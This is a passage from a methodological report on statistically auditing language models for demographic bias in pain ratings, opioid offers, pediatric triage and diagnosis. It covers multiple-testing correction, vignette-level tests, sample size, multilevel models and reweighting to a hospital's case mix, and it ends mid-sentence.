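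The *Holm* procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by seven, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by six, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The first two pass. The third, 0.012, is above its limit of 0.0100, so it and all larger p-values fail. Both Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false positive in the family of comparisons at or below 5%, however the tests are related, and Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni.

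The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by its rank and dividing by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Here that is the fifth, so five differences are significant, including the fourth, which is above its own limit. The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so a long list of findings may include a few false positives.

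Researchers often report Holm-adjusted p-values, which they compare directly with 0.05. The adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value in a family of seven by seven, so 0.004 becomes 0.028.

### Six findings or none

Young and Matthews divided the 1,386 comparisons into 198 families of seven that shared a configuration, a set of vignettes, a cue and an outcome, and applied the Holm procedure within each family. They also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 1,386 comparisons together. The six differences that remained significant after the Holm correction all came from Q-Pain vignettes with explicit labels.

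| Configuration | Outcome | Patient | Difference from White man (95% interval) | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black woman | +0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.005 |
| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Pain rating | Black woman | +0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Pain rating | Black man | +0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black man | +0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.014 |
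| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black man | +10.3 points (4.0 to 17.7) | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black woman | +10.0 points (3.3 to 17.3) | 0.047 |

When applied to the same family of comparisons, Benjamini-Hochberg finds every result significant that Holm does. It found fewer significant results here only because its family was 198 times as large. Beam's adjusted value of 0.005 corresponds to an original p-value of about 0.0007, the smallest in the study. In a family of 1,386, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.000036. A value of 0.0007 could have passed only if at least 20 comparisons had p-values that small.

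Individually, the six results that survived correction are weak evidence of a group effect. If no model treated any group differently, each family would still have up to a 5% chance of a false positive. The 96 families based on six vignettes could not produce one, for a reason explained below. At a 5% rate, about five of the other 102 families would produce one, and the six results came from five families. Chance alone could also produce up to about 57 uncorrected p-values below 0.05, and the audit found 25.

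A hospital that plans to use only one configuration might choose a family between these two extremes. Each configuration has 42 comparisons on the Q-Pain vignettes. If the Holm procedure covers all 42, Beam's difference remains significant, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.03, and the other five do not. In the same data, the number of significant differences falls from six to one to none as the family grows from 7 to 42 to 1,386 comparisons.

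The right family of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A claim about one outcome in one configuration, chosen before seeing any results, needs correction only for the groups compared. A search through all the configurations for significant differences needs correction for all 1,386 comparisons. "None" then means that no individual comparison is significant after that correction, though small differences may still exist in many of them.

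The six results are all in the same direction, which suggests there may be such a pattern. With explicit labels, the difference in pain ratings between Black and White patients, averaged over men and women, was positive in 15 of 17 configurations, with a median of 0.03 points. With names, it was positive in 12, with a median of 0.02. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the configurations all answered the same 50 vignettes and some are the same model with different settings. An auditor could test the pattern on new vignettes with one planned comparison, the Black-White difference averaged over all configurations, which would need no correction for multiple comparisons.

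Young and Matthews call their analyses exploratory. They preregistered neither part of the study and wrote its two hypotheses after seeing the first part's results. They committed the analysis script for the second part before data collection ended, but later changed how it calculated p-values. Between two interim runs, one Holm-adjusted p-value had moved from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed. The script estimated p-values from 10,000 random draws, and adding another configuration had changed those draws. The final version uses 200,000 draws for each comparison. Ten thousand draws are too few to measure a p-value near 0.000036, so studies with large families of comparisons need many more draws or an exact calculation.

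### Why no result from six vignettes could survive

The draws are part of a *sign-flip test*, which treats each vignette as an independent unit. For each vignette, the auditor averages the difference between the two groups over all runs. If the patient's group makes no difference, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. The auditor therefore reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the overall mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

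The differences on six vignettes can have 2⁶, or 64, combinations of signs. In the most extreme result, all six differences point the same way. Two of the 64 combinations do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The Holm correction multiplies it by seven, which gives 0.22. Even if a model gave every Black woman a lower rating than every White man on all six vignettes, the result would not be significant.

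With V vignettes, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^V. The result can remain significant after correction for seven comparisons only if 7 × 2/2^V is at most 0.05. This product is 0.055 with eight vignettes and 0.027 with nine, so the auditor needs at least nine. For one comparison to remain significant on its own after correction for 1,386 comparisons, the auditor needs at least 16 vignettes.

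These are minimums, and an audit of that size would have little power. If each vignette had an 80% chance of showing a difference in the direction of the true effect, all nine would do so in only 13% of audits.

Repeated runs do not remove the limit, because they add no vignettes. The first part of the study treated every pair of responses as independent. In that analysis, Gemma 3 12B's higher pain rating for Hispanic women with name cues had a p-value of 0.015, or 0.10 after the Holm correction. When Young and Matthews reanalyzed the same difference with the vignette as the unit of analysis, the corrected p-value was 1.

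### What correction costs in sample size

A stricter limit requires a larger sample for the same power. In the worked design, the true difference had to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero. With H tests, the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with a larger critical value C, so the sample has to grow by a factor of

((C + 0.84)/2.80)²

Lazzeroni and Ray (2010) derive this formula for genetic studies in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power* and point out that the factor does not depend on the size of the effect or of the original sample. The table applies the factor to the 9,000 pairs that the worked design needed to detect a two-point threshold shift. The row for 36 tests corresponds to the planned comparisons in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit.

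| Tests | Sample factor | Pairs needed per comparison | Power if the sample stays at 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 7 | 1.59 | 14,300 | 54% |
| 36 | 2.08 | 18,700 | 35% |
| 1,386 | 3.15 | 28,400 | 9% |

The required sample size grows fastest over the first few tests. Going from one test to seven increases it by 59%, whereas Lazzeroni and Ray calculate that going from one million tests to ten million increases it by only 13%. Their rule of thumb at 80% power is that H tests require 1 + 0.68 × log₁₀(H) times the sample needed for one test, which gives 3.1 times for 1,386 tests.

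The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can need a much smaller increase in sample size if many differences are real. Suppose a tenth of the 1,386 comparisons have true effects of equal size and the audit detects 80% of them. The p-value limit is then about 0.004, and the sample has to grow by a factor of only 1.75.

With a fixed total number of responses, adding groups also leaves fewer responses for each group, and this usually reduces power more than the correction does. The next table assumes a total of 18,000 responses, one run per version of each vignette and a discordance rate of 8.7%. Each vignette has a version for every group, so an audit with more groups has fewer vignettes.

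| Groups | Vignettes | Detectable difference, no correction | Detectable difference, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,000 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 8 | 2,250 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 32 | 560 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

With eight groups, spreading the budget doubles the smallest detectable difference, and correcting for seven comparisons increases it by another quarter. Skipping the correction therefore recovers only a small part of the lost precision. Testing fewer groups, or averaging over one attribute when comparing another, recovers more.

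Audits that rely on hospital records lose precision even faster, because auditors cannot choose how many patients are in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of 5,000 patients with diabetes, including 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 intersections of gender, age and race in these data, eight have fewer than ten patients. A counterfactual audit can include as many vignettes for the rarest intersection as for the most common one.

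The pain audit's paid responses from hosted models cost $14.68 in total, so adding groups would have little effect on the budget. The number of vignettes limited how small a difference the audit could detect. With 50 vignettes, the minimum detectable difference in opioid offers for DeepSeek with reasoning on was 8.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 950 vignettes, or 1,500 after correction for seven groups.

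### One reference for seven comparisons

All seven comparisons use White men as the reference group, so they can all shift together. For example, when names conveyed the patient's group, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, by 0.03 to 0.12 points.

Each group had two names, and the two for White men gave different results. The average rating was 7.67 for Greg Baker, the lowest of all 16 names, and 7.77 for Todd Walsh, which was within the range of the others. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the audit had used Greg Baker as the only name for White men, its results would have suggested that Gemma rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's.

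A few answers could account for the difference between the two names. Each average comes from 30 responses, five on each of the six vignettes, so the ratings add up to about 230 for Greg Baker and 233 for Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference, but they treat it as a possible explanation.

Seven differences in the same direction are weak evidence of a group effect when all seven comparisons share a reference group. If the comparisons were independent and the group had no effect, all seven would have the same sign in 2 of 128 audits, or 1.6%. With a shared reference, they have the same sign whenever the reference has the highest or lowest average of the eight groups, which happens by chance in 2 of 8 audits, or 25%. When given names, two of the first four models recommended strong opioids less often for each of the other seven groups than for White men, and Young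 and Matthews rightly did not count this as evidence.

A shared reference group can also make a change of settings look like a change in disparity, because a shift in that group's ratings changes every difference measured against it. With name cues, switching on DeepSeek's reasoning lowered the difference in pain ratings between Black and White men by 0.21 points, a significant change after correction. The differences for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women also fell by about 0.15 points. A rise in White men's ratings would produce the same pattern.

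Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one name. Across the 16 names, Gemma's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.05 points, part of which is run-to-run noise. If names accounted for all of that variation, they would add a standard error to the difference between two groups of 0.07 points with one name per group, 0.05 with two and 0.02 with ten. More runs with the same names would not reduce this error. For the Q-Pain vignettes, Young and Matthews used ten first names per group. Even ten names cannot isolate race if they all share another association, such as age or region.

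### The largest gap among many groups

Auditors often summarize their results with the gap between the groups that fare best and worst. This figure overstates the true gap, because noise raises some groups' estimates and lowers those of others, and the auditor picks the extremes. Suppose every group has the same true decision rate and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The average gap between the highest and lowest estimates is then 1.1 points with two groups, 2.8 with eight and 4.1 with 32.

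*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six summary measures of this kind, including the largest gap, the average absolute deviation and the variance between groups. In simulations of 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compares such scores could conclude that a model discriminates more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

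For the variance, the error has a simple form:

expected variance of the estimates = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term corrects the estimate. If eight groups' rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each has a standard error of 1 point, the corrected variance is 2.25 − 1, or 1.25, and the true standard deviation is about 1.1 points. In a counterfactual audit, the standard errors should leave out differences between vignettes, because these affect every group equally and including them would make the auditor subtract too much.

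The ordinary bootstrap does not solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of equal size with identical true performance. Even when they subtracted the sampling variance once, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups included the true value of zero in none of 1,000 simulations. When they also subtracted the noise from resampling, the intervals included zero in 99.7% of simulations.

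They also tested a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With the usual calculation, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified seemed to vary significantly by race and by age. After the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero.

The largest of the pain audit's 238 differences in pain ratings on the Q-Pain vignettes was Beam's +0.17 points for Black women, with a standard error of about 0.05. If all 238 true differences were zero and the estimates were independent, the largest estimate would still average about three standard errors from zero, or 0.15 points at Beam's precision. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.17. An auditor can avoid this selection effect by testing Beam again on new vignettes and reporting only the new estimate.

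### Multilevel models for small intersections

A *multilevel model* deals with noisy estimates by analyzing all the intersections together. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, describe how it combines each group's own average with the average over all groups:

model estimate = R × group average + (1 − R) × overall average

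R, the reliability, is the variance of the true values between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the group's average. R is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one.

Suppose the true differences between the intersections and the reference have a mean of −1 point and a standard deviation of 2 points. Two intersections each have an observed difference of −6 points. The first has a standard error of 1 point, so its R is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and its model estimate is −5 points. The second has a standard error of 4 points, so its R is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and its model estimate is −2 points.

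In a simulated survey of 33,000 people, Evans and colleagues divided respondents by sex, race, education, income and age into 384 groups, 37 of them with fewer than ten people. The groups' average levels of a blood sugar marker ranged from 23.5 to 53.8. The model narrowed the range to between 34.2 and 48.1, mainly by changing the small groups' estimates. Because it pulls in extreme estimates, the model reduces the problem of multiple testing.

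A second version of the model estimates the separate effect of each attribute, then pulls the estimate for each intersection towards the sum of its attributes' effects. For example, it would pull the estimate for Black women towards the effect of being Black plus the effect of being a woman. Evans and colleagues recommend this version because the sum is likely to be closer to the truth than a single average for everyone. Herlihy and colleagues used a related method that accepts some bias in exchange for less noise, and found it considerably more accurate than averaging each group separately, especially for small groups.

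However, the model can hide a group that really is different. Suppose 31 of 32 intersections have no disadvantage and one has a true disadvantage of 10 points. The variance between the true values is then about 3, and if each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, R is about 0.16. Even if the observed difference for the outlying group is −10 points, the model estimate is only about −2. The typical error over all 32 groups falls from 4 points to 1.6, but the auditor would probably miss the disadvantaged group.

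In records, this is likely to affect small minority groups most. Evans and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority, because the model pulls in the estimates for small groups more than others. A counterfactual audit can even out the pull by giving every group the same number of vignettes, but the pull can still hide an outlier. Using more vignettes helps. If the standard error in the example falls to 1 point, the model estimate for the outlying group is −7.7. An auditor should report the original estimates beside the model's and separately test any intersection identified in earlier evidence.

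Researchers also disagree about what these models reveal about disadvantage at intersections. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues raised concerns on this point, which Evans and colleagues called unfounded.

### Tight limits on pain ratings, looser ones on opioids

Young and Matthews also ran equivalence tests. All 574 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point on the 10-point scale. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests because it required every test to pass. On the Q-Pain vignettes, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

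The results for opioids are less precise. The table shows how many of the 238 Q-Pain differences were equivalent to zero within each margin.

| Outcome | Within 10 percentage points | Within 5 percentage points | Smallest margin that covers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid offered | 229 | 170 | 16.3 points |
| High dose | 222 | 118 | 15.7 points |

A hospital could hardly consider a 10-point difference negligible. On the six new vignettes, the data from the first four models could not rule out differences of about 20 points for strong opioids.

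Many of the comparisons of opioid offers passed because of a *ceiling effect*. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to White men in at least 95% of responses, and Llama 3.3 70B did so every time. Q-Pain's reference answer is to offer the opioid in all 50 vignettes, so the set contains few cases in which a model might reasonably refuse.

Near the ceiling, a small difference in rates can correspond to a large threshold shift. If a model offers the opioid to 97% of White men and 92% of another group, the log-odds are about 1.0 lower for the second group, which is a shift of ten severity points on the scale of the worked design. The same difference of 5 percentage points is a shift of only two severity points when the rate for White men is 50%. A margin of 5 percentage points is therefore a much weaker test of equal thresholds for the nine configurations near the ceiling.

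The pain ratings have a similar weakness. On Q-Pain, the vignette alone explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each configuration's ratings. On the six new vignettes, Llama 3.2 3B gave each vignette the same rating every time, whoever the patient was. The differences between groups were therefore exactly zero, which shows that the patient's group did not affect the ratings on those six vignettes but gives little evidence about borderline cases where the rating might change.

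## A children's triage audit on two sets of vignettes

The pain audit provides little evidence about borderline cases because its vignettes included few of them. Every audit's findings depend on its vignettes in this way, and most audits use only one set. In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. They then repeated the audit on a second set of 245 vignettes written in the style of the ESI handbook.

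### One added phrase at a time

Each model assigned an ESI level to the plain vignette. The researchers then added one line of context, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and asked again. The lines covered race, language, insurance, income and housing, and also circumstances such as department crowding. In the prompt, the researchers instructed the models to ignore all of them.

A companion paper, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers chose the visits. They started with about 117,600 visits by patients aged up to 21. They excluded patients who bypassed normal triage, those whose arrival was announced in advance, and those who came mainly for mental or behavioral health problems. These exclusions removed most level 1 patients. About 10,000 visits had reasonably complete notes, and the researchers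 selected 353 of them (the audit used 352). They say the set does not represent the whole department.

One check is consistent with these exclusions. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, one model moved all 352 patients to a more urgent level, which was possible only because it had not already placed any of them in level 1.

The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so their answers should have been repeatable. In five runs of the unchanged vignettes, seven of the ten models gave identical answers every time. Two others had noise floors below 1%. The tenth, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave different levels in 72% of pairs of runs, and the researchers dropped it.

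GPT-OSS-120B repeated all its answers on unchanged vignettes but changed 53% of them when the audit added a line about race or language. The audit had no sham line, such as one giving the color of the child's coat, so it cannot show how many answers would have changed whatever the line was about. Comparing two lines about the same attribute avoids much of this problem because both versions have added text.

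### Equal shift rates in opposite directions

The published results allow this comparison for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it that the researchers trained further on triage cases. The table shows how often each line changed the level that Qwen2.5-7B had assigned to the plain vignette. The last column is the share of patients moved to a more urgent level minus the share moved to a less urgent one.

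| Line added | Level changed | Less urgent | More urgent | Net, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% | −1.7 |
| Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% | −2.0 |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% | −9.4 |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.0% | +8.2 |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% | −17.6 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% | +13.1 |

The two housing lines changed almost the same share of answers, but in opposite directions. The net gap between them is 30.7 points in favor of children without stable housing, and the gap for language is 17.6 points in favor of children who need an interpreter. The gap between Black and White children is one vignette out of 352.

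The child's history was the same in both versions of these vignettes, and the prompt told the model to ignore the need for an interpreter. This differs from real triage, where a nurse might reasonably be more cautious if a language barrier makes the history uncertain.

Further training reduced the housing gap to 3.7 points and the language gap to 0.9. The trained model lowered the urgency of 10.5% of patients after a line about a busy night or weekend, which concerns Aljohani and colleagues, but it also lowered the urgency of 6.5% after a line about an ordinary weekday. After subtracting the patients whose urgency rose, the share whose urgency fell was only 2.0 points higher with the busy line than with the weekday line. The lines about crowding had the opposite effect, with the net share of patients rated more urgent 6.3 points higher for a crowded department than for a quiet one. The model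 therefore does not consistently lower urgency when the department is under strain.

### What carried over to the handbook vignettes

For the handbook vignettes, the researchers published only two sets of averages, one across all the lines about race and language and the other across all the lines about social and economic circumstances. The next table gives the averages for race and language. A positive net figure means that, across all the groups named, adding such a line raised patients' urgency ratings on balance.

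| Model | Changed, hospital | Changed, handbook | Net, hospital | Net, handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 4.6% | 3.5% | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 15.5% | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8% | 11.4% | +9.2 | +7.2 |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 12.6% | 10.0% | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-Text | 71.7% | 74.6% | +16.9 | +32.4 |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 40.5% | 29.4% | −22.2 | −17.0 |
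| MedLLaMA2-7B | 10.5% | 2.8% | +9.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.7% | 27.3% | +15.9 | +3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 26.3% | +10.2 | +0.6 |

The models that changed their answers most often on the hospital vignettes generally did so on the handbook vignettes too. Eight of the nine models leaned in the same direction on both sets, although some of the leans are close to zero. Effect sizes were less consistent. On the handbook vignettes, the change rates of Qwen2.5-14B and both GPT-OSS models fell by about half, and GPT-OSS-120B's 10-point lean almost disappeared.

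The handbook cases may be clearer. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) describes the handbook's case studies as having unambiguous triage levels, unlike nurses' first assessments in hospital records. However, the two sets also differ in their patients and writing style, and the handbook may have been in some models' training data.

The further-trained model's training data included 245 handbook vignettes, the same number as in the second test set, so these are probably the same vignettes. Its stability on that set is therefore weak evidence that it would be stable on new cases. But familiarity may have made little difference, because its change rate fell by about a quarter from the first set to the second, and the original Qwen2.5-7B's fell by about a fifth.

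Each model's general sensitivity to added lines carried over to the handbook vignettes, but the averages do not show whether the housing and language gaps did too.

### These vignettes or others like them

As in the worked design, a conclusion about a fixed set of vignettes is less uncertain than one about the population they came from.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answers in every run of the plain vignettes. If it was equally consistent after the added lines, its 30.7-point housing gap is exact for these 352 vignettes. For a population of similar visits, the gap has a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 37 points, assuming that the two lines' effects on a vignette are unrelated. The distinction matters more for a small gap, such as the further-trained model's 3.7 points, for which the same calculation gives an interval of about 1 to 7 points.

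When a model samples its answers, both intervals have some width. The next table is for an invented audit of 100 vignettes, with a noise floor of 20% and a true effect whose standard deviation across vignettes is 15 points. It uses the variance formula from the worked design, but the middle column leaves out the variation between vignettes.

| Runs per version | Margin for these 100 vignettes | Margin for the population |
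|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.8 points | ±9.2 points |
| 20 | ±2.0 points | ±3.5 points |
| 200 | ±0.6 points | ±3.0 points |

Suppose this audit finds a difference of −3 points with 20 runs. The interval for these vignettes is −5.0 to −1.0, so the model disadvantages women on this set. The interval for the population is −6.5 to +0.5, so another 100 vignettes might show no disadvantage.

Psychologists have discussed this problem for half a century. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating their participants as a sample of people but their words as if they were the only ones in the language. A few unusual words could then make a difference between two kinds of words statistically significant. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) made the same argument about experimental materials such as photographs of faces. According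 to Wolsiefer, researchers who ignore variation between stimuli in their analysis can generalize only to new participants who see exactly the same stimuli.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that adding participants cannot make up for too few stimuli. Suppose an experiment uses eight stimuli, half in each condition, and differences between stimuli account for 30% of the variance. The paper's formula then gives a power of about 20% for a medium-sized effect, even with unlimited participants. With 32 stimuli, the limit rises to about 70%. Counterfactual pairs avoid part of this problem because differences in severity between vignettes cancel out, but the effect of the patient's group still varies from one vignette to another.

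The population interval also assumes that the auditor sampled the vignettes from that population. For the children's audit, the population is at most one hospital's well-documented visits that met the selection rules. The handbook cases were written to teach nurses, so they are not a sample of any group of patients.

### Clear cases and ambiguous cases

Whether an audit finds a disparity can depend on which vignettes it uses. McCalla and colleagues described patients with every combination of two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, two income levels, two levels of English and two kinds of residence. They put each of the 192 descriptions into a clear and an ambiguous case of anorexia, each written in three styles, which made 1,152 vignettes.

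In the clear cases, the patient counted every calorie and feared gaining weight despite medical warnings. The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly every answer, so the groups could hardly differ. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of answers for Asian patients, 25.4% for White patients, 15.6% for Black patients and 7.4% for Latine (Latino or Latina) patients. They diagnosed depression in 71% of answers for Latine patients and 24.8% for White patients.

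An equally large shift in odds could have gone unnoticed on the clear cases. On the ambiguous cases, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis for Latine patients were about one-fifth of those for White patients. If the diagnosis rate for White patients on the clear cases is 99.9%, their odds are 999 to 1. One-fifth of that is about 200 to 1, or 99.5%. With the study's 1,440 answers per group on the clear cases, Latine patients would get about six more answers other than anorexia than White patients.

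An auditor who used only the clear cases would probably have reported that the models treat all groups alike, while the ambiguous cases alone would have shown a 39-point gap in anorexia diagnoses between Asian and Latine patients. Neither result is a good estimate of the gap in an ordinary clinic, because that gap depends on how many of the clinic's cases are ambiguous, which can't be determined from the vignettes.

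Making a case ambiguous can also change which answer is right. McCalla and colleagues say that their ambiguous cases were mainly consistent with anorexia. In their published example, however, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight and has an unremarkable body image assessment. Depression may well be a better diagnosis for that patient. The clinical text was identical across groups, so the differences between groups remain, but they do not show that the models missed anorexia in Latine patients.

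The reported intervals are too narrow for conclusions about other ambiguous cases. The odds ratio for depression in Latine patients compared with White patients was 9.57, with an interval of 8.00 to 11.45. The analysis allowed for differences between models but not between clinical texts. The ambiguous vignettes were all based on the same illness, written in only three styles. If these count as three independent texts, a sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.25 even when the effect is in the same direction in all three.

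### The Heckman-Siegelman objection

Matched pairs have another weakness if the auditor makes every case similarly severe. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection in 1993 about studies that send employers matched applications from different racial groups. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains their argument and offers a solution.

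Suppose an employer interviews applicants whose expected ability is above a fixed threshold. Ability depends partly on qualities the résumé shows, which the researcher has matched, and partly on qualities it does not show. The employer believes these hidden qualities are equally good on average in both groups but vary more among White applicants. If the résumés are weak, only applicants with exceptional hidden qualities meet the threshold, and more of those are White. If the résumés are strong, only applicants with very poor hidden qualities fall below it, and more of those are White too.

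For example, let the hidden qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for White applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants. With résumés one unit below the bar, 15.9% of White applicants and 10.6% of Black applicants get an interview. With résumés one unit above it, the rates are 84.1% and 89.4%. The employer applies the same bar to all applicants, but the study finds discrimination against Black applicants when it uses the weaker résumés and in their favor when it uses the stronger ones.

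A triage model could show the same pattern if its decisions respond less to severity for one group, which makes that group's curve flatter. In the invented example below, mild vignettes have a severity of 40 and serious ones have a severity of 60.

| Patients | Decision rate, mild | Decision rate, serious | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 70% | 50 |
| Women, flatter curve | 35% | 65% | 50 |
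| Women, higher threshold | 22% | 60% | 55 |

With only serious vignettes, an audit shows women at a disadvantage whether they have a flatter curve or a higher threshold, so the results can't distinguish the two. Adding mild vignettes separates them, because women with the flatter curve get the decision more often than men on these.

Neumark's solution is similar. The researcher varies the quality of the résumés and measures how strongly quality affects each group's chances. If better résumés help one group less, the researcher attributes this to greater variation in that group's hidden qualities, and can then estimate discrimination separately from the difference in variation. In one American study, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names.

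This solution assumes that employers value the same qualification equally in both groups. If they give less credit to Black applicants' qualifications, the difference will wrongly appear as greater variation. With several qualifications, the researcher can partly test the assumption by checking whether each one's effect is weaker by the same proportion.

The correction can change a study's conclusions. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten studies they found with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained. In the labor market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction estimates an extra quantity, which makes the results less precise.

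Neumark regards the part of a gap that comes from unequal variation as largely an artifact of the study, but this is less convincing for triage. If a model's flatter curve sends fewer seriously ill women to urgent care, those women wait longer whether or not the thresholds are equal. An auditor should therefore vary severity and report the gap at each level. For graded vignettes, the regression needs a term that lets the effect of severity differ between women and men.

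### Weighting results to a hospital's patients

A hospital needs to know the average difference for its own patients, whose complaints may differ greatly from those in the audit. The auditor can estimate this by reweighting, which means multiplying the difference for each complaint by that complaint's share of the hospital's visits and adding the results.

Suppose an audit has 400 vignettes about chest pain and 400 about abdominal pain, and for each complaint a tenth of the pairs are discordant. Women get the urgent decision 6 percentage points less often than men for chest pain (95% interval −9.1 to −2.9) and 4 points more often for abdominal pain (0.9 to 7.1). The table shows the average difference for three mixes of patients.

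| Share with chest pain | Share with abdominal pain | Average difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the audit | 50% | −1.0 | −3.2 to 1.2 |
| 20%, a general hospital | 80% | +2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6 |
| 70%, a heart center | 30% | −3.0 | −5.4 to −0.6 |

The audit's own average is not significant, although the difference for each complaint is. On average, the model disadvantages women at the heart center and may favor them at the general hospital. All three averages hide how the model's treatment of women differs between the complaints. A woman with chest pain gains nothing from the model's more generous treatment of women with abdominal pain, so the auditor should report each complaint separately as well as the average.

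Real audits contain differences of this kind. In the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, DeepSeek's flips were far more one-sided for chest pain than for other complaints. In the eating-disorder study, the models diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of answers for women and 29.8% for men, a gap of 12 points. Among Latine patients, however, the rate was higher for women (13.8%) than for men (1.0%). For the other three groups combined, the rate was about 21 points higher for men, so the overall gap doesn't match either result.

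Reweighting works only if every common complaint has enough vignettes. Wells (1999) argues more generally that a study needs several examples of a category whenever the examples may differ. If the 800 vignettes in the example covered 20 complaints equally, each complaint would have 40, and the margin of error for each would be almost 10 points either way. The ChatGPT Health study had only 30 clinical scenarios for 21 areas of medicine.

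A complaint that is common in the hospital but rare in the audit can make the estimate of the hospital's average difference much less precise. For example, one complaint might account for 30% of visits but only 16 of the 800 vignettes. If a tenth of the pairs are discordant, the estimated difference for that complaint has a standard error of 7.9 points. Weighted by its 30% share of visits, the complaint contributes 2.4 points of standard error to the hospital's average, more than twice the standard error of the audit's unweighted average.

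Reweighting cannot account for complaints or severity levels that have no vignettes. The children's audit, for example, provides no information about behavioral-health visits. An auditor who matches a hospital's share of chest-pain patients but uses mostly borderline cases will still overstate the effect of a threshold shift. The weights therefore have to cover severity within each complaint, which requires more vignettes.

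### What the text leaves out, and how to word the claim

Even a perfectly weighted set of vignettes covers only what a nurse might write down, not what the nurse sees at the bedside or learns by rechecking later. With young children, much of the history comes from a parent, whose manner and fluency may also influence the nurse.

A vignette also presents all its information at once. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) instead tested models on triage conversations, where evidence arrives piece by piece, and reported that they relied too heavily on the patient's main complaint. A model that settles on an answer early might respond differently to a demographic detail depending on when it appears, but an audit that uses complete vignettes cannot test this.

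Removing the vital signs also changed GPT-4o's decisions in the companion study to the children's audit. The share of all patients whom nurses assigned to level 2 but GPT-4o assigned to a less urgent level rose from 2.3% to 8.3%. That test did not compare demographic groups, so nobody knows whether the gaps in the children's audit would grow or shrink with the sparse notes common in real departments.

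An accurate claim names the configuration, the prompt, the demographic cue and the source of the vignettes, and then states what the audit left out. For the housing result, it could read:

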